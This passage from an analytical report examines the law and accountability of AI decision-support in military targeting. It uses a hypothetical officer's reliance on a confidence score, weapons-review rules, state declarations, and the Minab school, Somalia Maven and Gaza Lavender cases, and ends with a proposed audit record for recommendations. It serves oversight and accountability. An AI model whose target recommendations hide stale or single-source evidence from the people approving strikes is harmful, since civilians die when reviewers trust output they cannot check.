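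A German case lends this some support. In September 2009, Colonel Georg Klein ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked near Kunduz, Afghanistan. He relied heavily on an informant who reported that only insurgents were present, and he turned down the pilots' suggestion of a low pass to scare people away. The strike killed many civilians. In 2016, Germany's Federal Court of Justice found that Klein had not breached his duty, because he had used the reconnaissance available to him and could not have recognised that civilians were there.

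The case against the officer is that she did not know what she was relying on. Klein could question his informant through an intermediary, and did so several times. The officer had a score that might have been based on an image from that morning or from the previous year. The chance of error was 13% only if the score was well calibrated for this town, and as high as 60% if a clinic's generator and radio mast could have set off both sensors. The possible losses were unequal, since her forces might have found the command post again but nobody could bring back the patients. She also had nine minutes in which to ask someone how old the image was.

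On these facts, the case against her is stronger. She could see that the date was missing, and she might have been able to get it with a call before the aircraft had to leave. If nobody knew the date, she should have waited for the drone, because waiting carried a one-in-four chance of losing a target that was not about to attack anyone. However, no court appears to have ruled on a commander's reliance on AI, and judges tend to give commanders some latitude.

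The answer changes with the facts.

| If one fact were different | Was it reasonable to rely on the score? |
|---|---|
| Another aircraft could arrive in ten minutes | Clearly not, because waiting would cost very little |
| No drone or satellite could look at the building for two days | More easily, but only after she had tried other sources, such as the patrol |
| Someone was firing rockets from the building at friendly troops | Probably, because the rockets showed military use and delay could cost lives; proportionality would still apply |
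| The screen showed a five-minute-old image and an independent radio intercept | Probably, because she could check the label against current evidence |
| The screen showed "clinic" as the second label | No, because she would have known of a specific reason for doubt, and perhaps for a warning |
| The score was 99% | Only slightly more, because she still would not know what it rested on |
| The drone's image arrived after she approved but before the bomb fell | She would have to cancel if it showed a clinic |

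A headquarters that wants its commanders to act lawfully and quickly would help them more by displaying a date and a source than by raising the model's confidence score, even to 99%.

The test is weak when a whole headquarters uses the same poor display, because each officer can plead, perhaps correctly, that nobody had the date. But Article 57 also binds those who plan attacks. If planners could easily have put the date on the screen and chose not to, it is hard to say they did everything feasible, even if the officer acted reasonably. Whether anyone would be liable for that failure is a separate question.

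### Do weapons reviews cover decision-support software?

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops or acquires "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. If this covers AI decision-support software, lawyers should examine the display before an officer uses it.

The argument for exempting decision-support software from weapons review is that, like a map, it does not itself injure or destroy, so it is not a weapon in the ordinary sense of the word. Armed forces do not submit binoculars, radios or spreadsheets for weapons review, although they all help to find targets. The legality of advice depends on what a person does with it, so a reviewer could rarely declare it prohibited in advance. Reviewing every program that informs an attack could also overwhelm a small legal office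 and delay its work on actual weapons.

The treaty, however, covers means and methods of warfare as well as weapons. A headquarters that finds most of its targets with one ranking program has arguably made that program part of its method of attack. The program then has more influence on who dies than the choice between two types of bomb, which lawyers do review, and the same flaw can recur in thousands of strikes. A reviewer could also ask whether a trained person using the program's display can verify a target in the time normally allowed. If the display hides the age of the evidence and staff have three minutes, they may often be unable to do so.

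The second argument is persuasive for software that recommends targets, but much less so for software that schedules fuel deliveries. A sensible dividing line would be whether the software's output normally affects what forces attack.

State practice is limited and mixed. American policy requires legal reviews of weapons and weapon systems. A 2011 US Air Force instruction extended them to cyber capabilities, including software meant to disrupt or destroy an adversary's systems, but exempted software meant solely to gain access to data. Governments can evidently review software, but the Air Force based its requirement on harmful effects, and the officer's program would be exempt under that test. The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI is broader, recommending "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" for military AI capabilities, among which it expressly includes decision-support systems.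 But the Declaration is voluntary, and a state could choose a step other than legal review.

### The Red Cross position

The ICRC considers that relying on a single system's output to decide whether something is a military objective is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess all available sources. The officer's case closely fits this description. The ICRC is a humanitarian organisation and its opinion is not legally binding, but courts and military lawyers often take its readings of the law seriously.

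The ICRC urges particular caution about systems that recommend actions or make predictions, because machine-learning systems can fail in ways that no tester anticipated and because enemies behave deceptively, which soon makes training data out of date. The ICRC also worries about bias against people who carry weapons legitimately, such as police officers. A detector that has learned to associate rifles with fighters could mark a police station, and a military officer who expected to find fighters there might see no reason to object.

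The ICRC has long asked for cross-checks and time to deliberate. It also wants technical standards that build such safeguards into the software, and training that covers enemy deception. The demands for cross-checks and time conflict to some extent, because checking every output against several sources leaves less time to deliberate. A headquarters could meet both only by reviewing fewer targets or employing more staff. The ICRC's observations do not specify how many minutes or sources would be enough.

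### What have states agreed on military AI?

The United States launched the Political Declaration in 2023, and nearly 60 states have endorsed it. They agree that the methods, data sources and documentation behind military AI should be transparent to and auditable by their own relevant personnel. They also agree that users should be trained well enough to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The wording on transparency closely follows the Pentagon's 2020 principles and, like them, does not specify what an operator's screen must show.

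International summits on responsible military AI have produced similar texts. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 states, including the United States, endorsed a document calling for personnel to be able to understand, explain and trace the outputs of military AI. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the summit's principles, which include human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and training. The United States and China did not endorse them.

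The United States has also withdrawn its support at the United Nations, where it voted for the first General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024 but against its successor a year later (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). The second resolution passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). It covers military AI in general, including decision support, but in practice it only arranges further discussion. States met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, the first such meeting under UN auspices (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026). UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, was to give the General Assembly's disarmament committee a factual summary.

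A separate resolution adopted on the same day in 2025 demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. These systems warn and advise leaders, so the resolution is one of the few UN texts aimed at a specific kind of decision support. It passed by 118 votes to 9. Six of the nine states that voted against it have nuclear weapons or are widely believed to have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

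#### The 2026 talks on autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have produced more detailed draft requirements. The *Rolling text* (2025) from the convention's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE on LAWS) would have states reduce automation bias, provide understandable interfaces, train staff in a system's limits, and review any modification that significantly changes how a weapon identifies targets. A July 2026 draft added traceability and explainability, which the ICRC urged governments to keep. These measures would suit an officer's decision-support software at least as well as autonomous weapons.

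The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The earlier drafts are therefore an unreliable guide to what states accepted. According to the chair's summary, the report still includes a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects.

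The report covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, which excludes software that only advises. But the chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of the purpose or main function its designers intended. If engineers made the officer's platform able to launch a weapon without approval, it might therefore be covered even if her headquarters always required a person to approve the launch.

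The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets that the attackers have identified, such as a particular formation, and a category of targets from which the system selects what to attack. This distinction would also be useful for systems that give advice. A commander who examines each of forty buildings before approving the list has chosen the targets, while one who approves "all command posts near the bridge" has left most of the choice to the software.

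Governments then had to decide what to do with the report. In October 2026, 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, while five, including the United States and Russia, opposed it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention has 128 parties but decides by consensus, so a few objectors could block a treaty mandate. On 21 November, its review conference gave experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Activists quoted in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called the mandate "watered-down", and the ICRC regretted the missed opportunity.

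Nadibaidze and colleagues argued in 2024 that the focus on autonomous weapons had overshadowed other military uses of AI that might be more influential. They proposed binding rules, standards developed through practice, or both, to protect the human role in all uses of force. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions even on autonomous weapons, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. A binding treaty that covers AI advice therefore looks unlikely soon. States could more easily begin by publishing how they apply Article 57 to machine recommendations, including when an officer must obtain a current image before approving a strike.

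## What do the strikes in Iran, Somalia and Gaza show?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. This is the best-documented mistaken strike in which AI decision support reportedly played a role, although nobody has shown that the software caused the mistake. The evidence from Somalia and Gaza covers many more strikes but is less detailed about each one.

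### The attack on the school in Minab

The school was closing early because the war had begun. According to Airwars (2026), a British organisation that records civilian casualties, many bereaved parents said they had half an hour or less between the first notice of the closure and the attack. The first missile struck at around 11.20 am. A Red Crescent doctor said that the principal and a teacher then moved a group of pupils to the prayer room for protection, and that the second missile hit that area too.

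Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media at first reported 168, and American news outlets cited Iranian officials as saying at least 175. In April, the county prosecutor lowered the official toll to 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Airwars, which adds names from an official list to its minimum only if independent sources confirm them, at first gave a minimum of 152. By October, it had identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger.

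### How did a school remain a military target?

The school was once part of an Iranian naval base, but a wall has separated the two since 2015, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The report adds that the school may still have had ties to the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

Satellite images showed separate entrances, a playground and sports markings at the school years before the attack, according to The New Indian Express's summary of a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026. The school also had a colourful website, as Reuters reported in *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, published in The Business Standard.

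At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst used a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement is years late. Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and in the mid-2010s some of the target data for Syria were already 10 or 20 years old.

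The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, four years after the wall went up, and should have shown the wall. Its age therefore can't fully explain the mistake. Reviewers may have looked at the picture with the words "military facility" already in mind, or they may have checked the coordinates without studying the building.

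Accounts differ on what the planners thought the building was. Bloomberg's sources say it was recorded as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Newser, summarising American newspaper reports, cites people familiar with the operation who said the military had listed it as a factory, possibly confusing it with a nearby arms depot. A United Nations inquiry found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. These accounts could be compatible if, for example, a report about the commander moved an old entry up the target list, but that is a guess, and outsiders would need the target folder to test it.

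### Which checks took place?

The military normally selects a fixed site like this one well in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, March 2026) reported the views of former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They thought the compound was probably on a list that Central Command had kept for decades and military lawyers had scrutinised. People would have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the attack. If they had seen anything odd, they would normally have asked for computer vision software to compare older and newer images. The sources did not know whether anyone made that request.

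Bloomberg's sources said that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, legal advisers and commanders all reviewed the target, and that confidence in its military label stayed high throughout. But these reviewers apparently all started from the same record, so the later reviews may have added very little.

It is unclear whether anyone requested target vetting, the optional check by intelligence agencies. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the founding director of Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for such jobs.

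Talks with Iran collapsed shortly before the war, and planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. Work on target lists that used to take hours took minutes with Maven's help, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which also relays Bloomberg's reporting.

Civilian-harm specialists might have approached the building differently, because they map the schools, homes and hospitals around a target and propose less risky ways to attack it. Central Command had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site. A letter published by the Office of Senator Luján (2026) cites reports that the Pentagon had cut civilian-harm staff at the combatant commands by more than 90% and removed specialists from the teams that develop targets.

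Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told senators that the nine others still worked on reducing civilian casualties but were now "integrated into other capacities", according to Spreading Justice's *Centcom office focused on reducing civilian deaths*. ProPublica reports that the command refilled "a handful" of the posts to help with the Iran campaign. A full team would at least have been looking for schools, but nobody can know whether it would have caught the mistake, since ten people could not have studied 1,000 targets closely in a few days.

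### Was Maven at fault?

Three accounts of the software's role compete.

| Source | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Former officials and others who spoke to Albergotti, March 2026 | People and outdated data were to blame, and AI would probably not have made this mistake | Knowledge of normal procedure and of parts of the campaign |
| Officials familiar with the Pentagon inquiry, via Bloomberg, September 2026 | Some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence | An unreleased investigation |
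| Palantir | It "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and no evidence shows its software was at fault | Company statement |

All three claims are compatible with an old record being the original mistake. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg add that people trusted Maven to do a check that Palantir says was not the company's job. If both are right, the software worked as designed and its users misunderstood the design. Nobody has made public what Central Command's staff learned in training about Maven's limits, which would help show whose misunderstanding it was.

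Albergotti's claim that AI would probably have caught the mistake is harder to accept as it stands. The military was already using Maven, and no report mentions a warning about this site. The claim is really about software that the military could have built or switched on, which could certainly have compared satellite images or searched the web for schools. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that Palantir built such tools after the attack, to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed.

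It is also unclear how the site got into Maven. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role for the language model, summarising documents, and says the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. The site was neither unknown nor moving, since it was an old compound on an existing list. Maven most likely took it from the old records and helped to rank it rather than finding it, though no official has confirmed this.

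### What has the United States admitted?

The United States at first denied striking the area, and President Trump said without evidence that Iran had done it, according to an NPR interview in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the missiles were American. On 4 March, the Pentagon showed reporters a map of its strikes that did not name Minab but had a red diamond at the city's location.

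Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced an investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, according to Fox News. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary finding that the United States was responsible. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*).

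By October, the Pentagon's main report on the Iran school strike had been nearly complete for months, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times. Hegseth's advisers had told some staff that they intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was ongoing and that there were no updates. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the report.

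Both chambers' drafts of the annual defence bill try to force the release of the investigation report. The House provision would require the Pentagon to send the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of its completion, so the Pentagon could withhold it by continuing to call the investigation unfinished.

### The United Nations inquiry

On 17 September, a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council reported reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. Its experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. They ruled out a stray missile and accidental damage from the attack on the neighbouring base. This fits the theory that a record was wrong, since the missiles apparently hit what the planners had targeted.

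The UN mission found that the United States was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, which goes beyond negligence, according to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* in The Straits Times. Press accounts of the Pentagon inquiry instead describe reviewers who were confident that the site was military. Both could be true if the United States as an institution knew of the risk through its analyst's note or its experience with old databases, but the people who approved this target did not. Whether a court could hold anyone responsible on that basis is a separate legal question, and the mission's report is not binding.

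The White House said that the Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, having withdrawn from the council over what it called anti-American rhetoric and antisemitism. As reported, neither explained how the school became a target. The same UN report accused Iran of crimes against humanity in its crackdown on protesters, which makes it harder to dismiss the mission as biased toward Iran.

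### Would transparency have prevented the strike?

Each reported failure at Minab calls for a different remedy.

| Reported failure | What could have exposed it before the attack |
|---|---|
| The analyst's note was in a separate tool | Operator transparency, but only after someone connected the tool to the target database |
| The record was years out of date | Operator transparency: the date when someone last checked how people used the building |
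| Several reviewers repeated one label | Operator transparency: provenance showing that their confidence came from a single record |
| Staff expected Maven to find outdated intelligence | Operator transparency: a list of the checks the software had and had not run |
| Vetting may not have happened | Traceability: a log that a supervisor could read before approving the strike |
| The command had almost no civilian-harm staff | Public disclosure, though newspapers had reported on the planned cuts in 2025 and the cuts went ahead |
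| Planners had days to approve over 1,000 targets | None, because the people in charge already knew |

Operator transparency appears most often, but the first row shows a limit, since a display can't show a note that the system never received. Even without the note, the display could have shown that nobody had confirmed the building's use since a certain date. A message such as "use of building last confirmed before 2015; no search of public sources" would have given a reviewer a reason to open a map.

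Traceability partly worked, since investigators reportedly found the note and identified the missing link, but this came too late to spare the school. Traceability could still have helped other people if the Americans had used those first hours to check their remaining targets for similar records. It is not publicly known whether they did.

The problem in the last row is the hardest to fix. Better displays make each check more useful, but people still have to do the checks. When a commander with a fixed number of staff orders 1,000 strikes in a day, that order limits how carefully the staff can check each one.

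### Somalia after Maven arrived

Minab is a single case, but *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars study from 18 November 2026, looked for a pattern over time in Somalia. American special forces at Baledogle airbase there received Maven's object-recognition software in December 2017. Developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led the software's integration, told Katrina Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars such as those in Iraq and Afghanistan.

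Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after the Maven software arrived, and found no evidence that Maven had reduced it. Information about which strikes used Maven is still classified, so he could not compare them with strikes that did not. His argument relies instead on comparing the periods before and after Maven arrived.

That challenges the claim that AI made this air campaign safer for civilians, but it doesn't show that AI made it more dangerous, because the rules on strikes and the number of strikes changed at almost the same time. In March 2017, Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which relaxed the rules on strikes there. Africa Command reported 35 strikes in 2017 and more than 60 in 2019. More strikes under looser rules would probably have killed more civilians even without AI.

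Whether a system appears to reduce civilian harm can depend on the measure used. In an invented example, 20 strikes kill 10 civilians in the year before a system arrives, and 60 strikes kill 24 in the year after. Total deaths have more than doubled, but deaths per strike have fallen from 0.5 to 0.4. A critic could cite the total and a supplier the rate, but neither figure would show what the software did. The total is the fairer measure if the system made the extra strikes possible, while the rate is fairer if the president would have ordered all 60 anyway.

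Closer investigation of Somalia by journalists and human rights groups after 2017 could also have raised the count of deaths, even if the true number had stayed the same. A better study would compare similar strikes flown in the same months and under the same rules, some with Maven and some without. Only the US military could supply the data, and it may not have them. In *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, published in March, Airwars quoted a military spokesperson who said there was "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes had relied on AI.

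Shabibi also describes an attack in Syria that shows how a correct detection can still contribute to harm. In October 2019, American forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim that they were civilians harmed in error and never released the results of a second review.

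If Barakat's account is right, the detector correctly detected a vehicle. The software provided no information about who was inside. A display could have made this clear by labelling the occupants "not identified", but the commander would still have had to decide, in the middle of a raid, whether an unknown vehicle was a threat.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Most public knowledge of Israel's systems comes from two investigations that the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, in November 2023 and April 2024. One system, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Another, Lavender, scores individuals on how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

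In November 2023, the Israeli army publicly described the Gospel as a way to produce targets quickly, with a human analyst checking each recommendation. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said earlier that year that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that during the 2021 war a machine produced 100 in a day, half of which the army attacked. His figures don't measure how many of the targets were correct.

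The allegations about Lavender are more serious. Six Israeli intelligence officers, all anonymous, told Abraham that the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. The officers said the army authorised wide use of the list after staff checked a random sample of several hundred of these people by hand and found that about 90% belonged to an armed group. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that the person was a man.

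At 90% accuracy, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would not have belonged to an armed group. If the sample contained 300 people, the margin of error runs from roughly 2,400 to 5,000. The estimate applies only to the list the staff sampled. According to the officers, the army sometimes lowered the score a person needed to count as a target, which would have added people the system rated less likely to be militants. They also said that police and civil defence workers could resemble militants in the data.

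Reviewing 37,000 people for twenty seconds each takes about 206 hours, or roughly seventeen 12-hour shifts for one person. A whole intelligence branch could have spent far longer. If the officer's account is typical, the reviews were short because of a choice about where to use staff, not because of the size of the list. But he described his own practice, and no document shows how common it was.

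The army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives whom forces could attack. Its stated rule that analysts must examine each target independently conflicts with the officers' account of how people used Lavender's output. The two accounts differ less on what the software does, because a database that combines sources about a person can also produce a score.

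Nobody outside the Israeli military appears to have tested Lavender, seen the sample of several hundred, or established how many people on the list the army attacked. The six officers gave similar accounts, which makes them somewhat more credible, but they all spoke to the same journalist, and readers can't judge what each officer was in a position to see.

Other reporting supports part of the officers' account. They said that the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant. In December 2024, the New York Times reported, from its own interviews and documents, that an order on the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians per strike. The order concerns how much harm commanders would accept, so it doesn't confirm the error rate or the 20-second reviews. It would have led to many civilian deaths even if every name on the list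 had been right.

### Have these systems spared civilians?

There is some evidence that software could help catch targeting mistakes. Maven once detected a shepherd in drone video far sooner than an analyst did. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that the tools Palantir added after the Minab strike have already found some anomalies. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and pass anything odd to a person.

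Such a check would probably take little staff time. If 10 of 1,000 targets were wrong, and software caught 8 of them but also flagged 5% of the correct ones, staff would have to recheck about 58 targets. At half an hour each, ten people could finish in about three hours. These rates are invented, but even a much less accurate tool would be worth having before the first day of a war, when many of the targets are fixed sites that planners have known about for years.

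It is unclear whether AI has reduced civilian deaths in practice. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, writes that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. Success is hard to verify because it usually leaves no evidence. If software leads an officer to drop a school from a target list, there is no strike for journalists to investigate. Armed forces could count such cases, but only if staff recorded why they rejected each target.

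Official counts of failure are no more reliable. Cooper told members of Congress that there was "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions", meaning the school in Minab, according to The Intercept (2026). This is a count of investigations, so it can't be used to claim an error rate of less than 0.01%. The command had one civilian-harm specialist to look into reports. An official quoted in the same article spoke of hundreds of cases in Iran and said that this specialist had not yet finished those from Yemen. The Intercept had earlier found that Southern Command, which attacked Venezuela in January, had no way to receive outside reports of casualties.

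The Pentagon may restore some of this capacity. In April, its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed restarting the civilian-protection programme with 70 full-time staff, or 35% of its former size, according to Defense One (2026). Colby wrote that this would cover investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims. The restarted programme would also produce some of the evidence needed to judge whether AI helps.

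Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which cause some horrific accidents but, in his view, fewer fatal ones than human drivers. Regulators can compare the two kinds of driving because they can count crashes and miles driven, and they know which cars were driving themselves. The public can't make a similar comparison for air strikes, because it has no reliable count of the mistakes and no list of the strikes that used AI.

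Albergotti also notes that automation allows more strikes. If software halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but tripled the number of strikes, wrong strikes would rise by half. Claims about precision therefore need to include the number of strikes.

People were making such mistakes long before these tools existed. Crootof (2026), a legal scholar, groups the Minab strike with an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and another in 2021 that killed 10 civilians whom the military had misidentified. A fair test would compare AI-supported targeting with that record rather than with perfection, but nobody outside the armed forces has the data to do this.

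### How the cases compare

In all three wars, the official position is that people made the decisions, and nothing in the reporting contradicts this. The software found, ranked or described targets, and a person approved each attack. In each case, the armed forces hold the records that would show how much the software mattered. The evidence available to outsiders is uneven. For Minab, it includes missile fragments, satellite images, a list of names and leaks from an official inquiry. The Somalia study has to infer Maven's effect from dates, and the account of Lavender depends largely on six anonymous officers.

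The reported errors also differed in kind and would need different remedies. In Minab, the software apparently passed on a false record about a building, which a current image or a web search could have corrected. Near Barisha, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander needed more time or another source to find out who was in it. Lavender's task was harder than either, because membership of an armed group isn't visible from above the way a wall or a playground is, and sometimes no single fact would settle it. In 20 seconds, a reviewer could confirm little more than that the target was a man.

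## What must be recorded, and who may see it?

Armed forces can disclose how a recommendation came about only if they have kept a record. US Central Command (CENTCOM, 2024) announced that American aircraft had attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria on 2 February 2024. One missile destroyed a parked car in al-Qaim, Iraq, and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing next to it. The military later accepted that it had killed him by mistake. Two years on, it said it could not tell whether AI had helped to select the car.

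### The February 2024 strikes

Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said later that month that computer vision had helped narrow down the targets. Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* called her statement the strongest known confirmation that the US military used such software to identify targets it then attacked. Moore said that Maven helped find possible targets but not verify them, that a person checked every step involving AI, and that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off".

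In 2026, Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to al-Rawi's death. A spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found no indication of AI in the targeting process, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. Both statements could be true if the investigators never looked for AI. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and reports that they have not examined the technology used in targeting.

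Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law, thinks the command is not keeping records of its targeting assessments and can't trace the intelligence behind a strike (The Independent, *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, 2026). Alternatively, the records may exist in a system that the investigators, or the spokesperson, could not search. In either case, the command can't count how often AI contributed to a mistaken strike. NGA now puts a standard label on intelligence products made with AI, but the label helps an investigator only if it stays attached to the target until the strike.

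### A sample record

The record below describes the invented strike on the clinic. For each field, the last column gives a question that an investigator could not answer without it.

| Field | Entry | Question lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Recommendation 4471; mission 212; bomb released 02:11, 14 March | Did AI contribute to this strike? |
| Inputs and dates | Satellite image, 3 March, 10:20; radio intercept, 13 March, 22:40 | How old was the evidence, and did it come from separate sources? |
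| Lists searched | No-strike list, version of 12 March; nearest entry: clinic, 60 metres away | Was the clinic missing from the list, or did the software fail to match it? |
| Models and software | Detector 4.2; matching program 1.9; language model of 20 February; display 7.3 | Which part failed, and who else was using it? |
| Settings | Minimum score 80%; maximum matching distance 50 metres | Would another setting have prevented the mistake? |
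| Prompt and answer | "We believe this is the command post. Please assess." Full answer saved | Did the wording of the request influence the answer? |
| Scores and alternatives | Command post 87%; clinic 9%; other 4% | Had the software produced the correct label at all? |
| Screen | Saved image showing "command post, 87%" and one guided bomb; no dates or second label | What could the officer see? |
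| Time on screen | Opened 02:04:10; approved 02:07:40; source list never opened | How long could she have spent checking? |
| Changes by people | Analyst moved the aim point four metres at 01:58 | Did a person or a program introduce the error? |
| Approval | Night-shift officer, under authority delegated on 12 March | Who decided, and did she have the authority? |
| Result | Building confirmed as a clinic, 16 March | Was the recommendation wrong? |

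An investigator could find one fault in this record within minutes. The program searched for protected sites only within 50 metres, so it missed the clinic's entry, which was 60 metres away. More urgently, staff can use the settings field to find every other target that passed the same 50-metre check and recheck those buildings before anyone attacks them.

The time field needs more caution because it shows only that the window was open for three and a half minutes. The officer may have spent three of them on the telephone to an analyst. If her superiors treat a long time on screen as proof of care, staff will learn to leave windows open.

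Opinions differ on how much of the software's inner workings the record must explain. In *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025), an Israeli colonel says he is sometimes satisfied with traceability instead of explainability, because he wants to monitor the critical parts of the process without following every "neuron". Marijan answers that an inquiry needs some explainability to establish whether the system malfunctioned or a person was at fault. Traceability is enough to expose the 50-metre limit. But if the detector had responded to a blue tint in the image, every field in the record could be accurate without revealing that, and engineers would have to run the detector again on altered images to find out.

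### Why is it hard to run a recommendation again?

A replay requires the same software, settings and data as on the night of the strike, and all of them tend to change. If engineers replace detector 4.2 with 4.3 the next morning, an investigator who tests 4.3 may get "clinic" and still not know why 4.2 produced "command post".

When a language model writes a summary for an officer, only the saved text shows what the officer read, because rerunning the same prompt can produce a different answer. Language models usually pick each word partly at random. Engineers can turn this randomness off, but small differences in how computers group and round their calculations can still change a word and the text that follows it. Suppose the officer received a misleading summary of a kind that the model writes 5% of the time. The chance that ten reruns all fail to produce one is 0.95^10, or about 60%, and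 an investigator would need 59 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Investigators can still use reruns to estimate how often the model makes a mistake.

Live data are even easier to lose. If someone adds a clinic to the no-strike list after a strike, a map that shows only current entries will make it look as if the clinic was listed that night. Older kinds of records can also disappear. In June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, setting off an explosion that killed at least 70 civilians. Nothing suggests that AI was involved. The Dutch military said it had overwritten its video of the aftermath because the footage showed nothing important. The inquiry led by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, asked for the footage and was told it had been destroyed, according to NL Times. The defence ministry found it at a military base in 2025, after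 the inquiry had reported, and it showed a devastated residential area.

One organisation might not hold everything an investigator needs, because Maven's detections, platform and language model come from different organisations. If the Pentagon finishes removing Claude, an investigator who wants to rerun a summary from the Iran war may need Anthropic's cooperation or a saved copy of the model.

### Remedies and their costs

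The obvious remedy is to keep every version of the system used in operations, along with the inputs to each recommendation. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit made with 49 experts and practitioners, recommends building decision traceability into testing and updates, and retesting after certain kinds of update. Marijan would also require suppliers to document how they developed and tested a system, and its known limits. A contract could also require them to keep retired versions working, which costs more than storing the files because old software may need old hardware.

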